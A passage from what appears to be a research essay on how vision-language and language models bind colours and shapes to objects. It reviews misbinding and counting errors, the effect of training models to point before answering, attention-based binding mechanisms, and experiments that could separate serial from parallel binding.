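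Extra reasoning did not help every model. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 44.4%, compared with 39.2% for the ordinary version, but the two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model scored almost the same. Mundra and colleagues report that asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help, but giving models the relevant part of the image did.

They also found that models did worse on the binding questions as the number of distractors rose, and better when the researchers greyed out or painted over distractors. Extra distractors also make the target harder to find, though, so misbinding may not be the cause of this decline. In Mundra and colleagues' counting results, averaged over all their models, the share of exact answers fell from 35% when three objects fit the description to 29% for five, 3% for seven and 0% for 14. These averages include many small models, so they are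 weak evidence about the best ones.

Image generators also do worse on prompts with many objects. In *SANEval* (2026), GPT Image 1's colour score fell from 0.62 for one object to 0.45 for more than ten. Much of the error is not misbinding, because the score was already low for one object, where there was no other object to swap colours with.

Nobody seems to have repeated Campbell and colleagues' description task on current models, so we don't know how many objects such a model can describe without misbinding. For text, Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments with long lists explain how open models look up an answer, but we can't infer the error rate of current commercial models from them.

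### Training a model to point

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* compares two ways of training a model to make fewer errors. The experimenters trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer immediately and another to write the coordinates, shape and colour of each object before answering. They did this for visual search and counting, and found similar trends in Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B.

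Each search image contained 50 objects. In training, an image had either one target or none. Both versions found single targets almost perfectly, even when the combination of colour and shape had never been a target in training. Only the version that pointed also worked on images with more targets. The direct version's failure is strange, because a search should become easier when more objects are targets. It may have learned to detect an odd one out, which would work for a single target and fail when most objects match.

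For counting, the training images had up to ten objects and the test images had 11 to 15. The direct version's accuracy fell to 0% at the larger counts, while the version that pointed still did well. The pointing version also did better when the colours and shapes were more or less varied than in training. The 0% is partly due to the answer format, because the direct version had never had to give an answer above ten. The pointing version hadn't either, but it numbered each object as it went and could read the total from the last label.

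But numbering alone does not explain the difference. One variant kept the labels but replaced the coordinates with dots, and another gave each description before its coordinates. Neither worked as well as writing the coordinates just before the description. Giving the direct version a longer prompt did not close the gap either, so the pointing version's advantage did not come from having more instructions.

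Frankland, Webb and Cohen's theory implies that training a model not to make binding errors should make it generalise less well, at least when it must answer immediately. In these experiments, the direct version fits this prediction. The pointing version avoids this loss because objects that share features interfere less when the model handles them one at a time.

The theory's explanation relies on a particular change in the code, though, and the paper does not show that this change occurred. A model forced to answer directly might develop conjunctive codes, or it might keep its shared features and learn a shortcut, which is the explanation the experimenters favour. Repeating their comparison of the 16 combinations of letter and colour after each kind of training would help show which happens. The direct version already succeeds with new target combinations, which is evidence against a simple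 list of memorised conjunctions.

Learning to point reduced Qwen's attention to distractors. To look more closely at what happens inside a model as it points, the experimenters used Molmo-7B, an open model that its developers had already trained to point. As Molmo wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention centred on the corresponding object, most closely in layer 19. When the experimenters replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for a second, the model tended to write the second object's coordinates.

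These replacements showed that Molmo keeps a simple record of its progress. When the experimenters moved its attention ahead to a later object, the model continued from there and skipped the objects in between. When they moved its attention back to an object it had already counted, the model went on to the objects still left instead of starting again from that point. A list of the current object's colour and shape would omit this record.

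Training on one task at a time does not make a model good at pointing in general. Accuracy was lower on photographs, and both versions struggled even with numbers of objects they had seen in training. Jia and colleagues gave models a way to point without any training, but on the photographs with two to ten objects, this reliably improved accuracy for only one of nine models. Several models placed their tags too far from the objects to be useful.

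### What makes binding tags emerge

Stronger models might also bind more items within a single pass. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a mechanism in Llama3-70B that tracks an item's role separately from its content. If the model is given "dog cat dog" and then "sun moon", it has to detect that the third item repeats the first in order to continue with "sun".

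Yang and colleagues describe three stages. Attention heads in early layers convert the words into abstract variables based on how the words relate to one another, so that "dog cat dog" becomes A, B, A. Heads in the middle layers predict the next variable in the pattern, and heads in later layers retrieve the word it stands for. A list containing only "dog", "cat", "sun" and "moon" would leave out the variables the model uses to answer. This task involves rules rather than matching attributes to objects, but a variable that can stand for any word has much in common with a binding tag.

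*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* studies when such mechanisms arise in small networks trained from scratch. The main task is the one above, with two rules, ABA and ABB. The experimenters averaged the activations for each rule and swapped the averages inside the network without changing any words. The flip rate is how often the network then gave the other rule's answer. A high rate means the network uses a representation of the rule that works for any words.

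With 200 training examples, the flip rate was near 0%, and with 100,000 or more it was 100%. The networks trained on few examples also failed on new sequences, so this comparison alone does not distinguish having the mechanism from simply doing the task well. Other experiments separated the two by varying which roles words could fill in training. The flip rate was 98% when every word could fill either role, but near 0% when each word always filled the same role. The networks trained with fixed roles still answered almost perfectly on sequences like those in training, so correct answers there did not show which method a network had learned.

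Training on a wider variety of rules also raised the flip rate. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the rate was 5% for networks trained on two rules and 95% for those trained on ten. Architecture mattered much less. Modified transformers reached about 90% or more, and a network with no attention reached 100%, though it took roughly twice as many training steps as the transformer to learn the task.

A second task tested binding tags. The networks saw sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and had to give Bob's attribute. Swapping the tags reversed the answer 100% of the time when any word could serve as a name or an attribute, but only 44% of the time when each word always had the same role. With a vocabulary of five words, the figure was 23%. A transformer and a network without attention both reached 100% under favourable conditions.

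A low flip rate in this task does not necessarily mean that binding is missing. The fact that "friendly" and "tall" are always attributes is not enough to determine which one is Bob's. But the network could find the earlier "Bob" and read the next word, which would bind the name to its attribute without a tag.

If these findings extend to large models, more varied training data should make binding tags more common, and a feature list without tags would omit more as models improve. But the networks were small, and they developed only the first of the three stages that Yang and colleagues describe. Ordinary language also resembles the unfavourable condition, because names seldom serve as attributes, yet Feng and Steinhardt found tags in large language models. A bigger network also doesn't necessarily develop such mechanisms sooner. With a vocabulary of 50 words, a 12-layer network first solved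 the rule task with a statistical shortcut and developed the abstract mechanism only after much more training, whereas a two-layer network developed it as it learned the task.

### One object per step or several at once

Suppose first that strong models bind features by processing objects one at a time. If a scene has five objects that share no colour or shape, a single feature list fits 120 ways of pairing the colours with the shapes, while a separate list for each object leaves only one. If the model has access to one object's features at each step, an ordered series of short lists, one per step, may describe its state faithfully without binding tags. This favours the reply, because the model would never need to represent all the pairings at once.

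The lists would then have to be kept separate and in order. Pooling them would restore all 120 pairings, so the defender would have to give up using a single list for the whole scene, which is the view critics attack. The lists would also have to record which location the model is attending to and which objects it has already handled, as the experiments with Molmo show.

Writing the steps down creates a further difficulty, because the model may then have to answer from its own text. If it has written "square, red; circle, blue" and must answer a question about the circle, it no longer has to bind colours to shapes in the image, but it still has to find which words in its notes belong together. It may do this with the same tags and lookups it uses for any other text. A short list per step works best when the model can answer as soon as it reaches the right object, but a question that compares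 two objects requires the features of both.

Suppose that strong models bind several objects in a single pass. A feature list without pairings would then become less complete as models improve and make fewer binding errors. If no two objects share a colour or shape and a model has all their pairings available, the list omits 4.6 bits for four objects, 21.8 for ten and 61.1 for twenty.

Opus 4.8's performance in Wick's search favours this second account. In Qwen2-VL, the heads that look up one object span about 16 layers, so a model that repeated this lookup 32 times in succession would need about 500 layers to finish in one pass. Opus more likely compares the target with many image regions in parallel. That would not require a separate tag for each letter, because a region's vector can contain both "red" and "T". A separate feature list for each region would then be enough, but a single list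 for the whole image would not.

The results for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini fit the first account better, since both did much worse with little or no reasoning. But extra reasoning could help a model understand a long description or check an answer, as well as help with binding. Different models may also bind in different ways.

Both accounts can be partly right about the same model. In the open models that Assouel and colleagues studied, many image patches carry location information at the same time, and the model uses this information to retrieve the features of one object. A short list could describe the features retrieved at that step, but it would omit the stored locations that determine what the model retrieves next.

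### Evidence that would separate them

A useful first experiment would be a swap test with 2 to 32 objects, run on the same model with no reasoning, with a fixed amount of reasoning, and with image tools. If the model processes objects one at a time, accuracy without reasoning should fall towards chance as the number of objects grows, while accuracy with reasoning stays high. If it binds many objects at once, accuracy should stay high in both cases. The researcher would need to make the objects large enough to see clearly and mark the one in question, so that the model does not have to find it from a description.

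Behaviour alone would not show which pairings the model represents at each step, so the next experiment needs an open model. Huang and colleagues' measure of binding information could help if researchers apply it to the vector the model uses to write its next word. Patch tokens may contain nearly all the pairings whether that vector contains one or all of them. With ten objects that share no colour or shape, the vector provides $\log_2 10$, or 3.3, bits beyond the feature list if it contains only the current object's pairing, and 21.8 bits if it contains them all.

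An intervention could then test whether the model uses those pairings. The researcher would let the model process the image and begin its answer, then stop later tokens from attending to the image. If the model had already bound several objects and carried the pairings forward, it could still describe them, but if it binds each object only when it starts to describe it, it would fail on the remaining objects. The model could also fail because the intervention damaged it, so the researcher should check that it can still report which colours are present.

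A researcher should also test whether the model's written steps control its answer. If the model relies on them, changing "square, red" to "square, blue" in those steps should change its later answers. If the answers stay the same, the model is using pairings from somewhere else, and a faithful feature list for each written step would not faithfully describe how the model answers.
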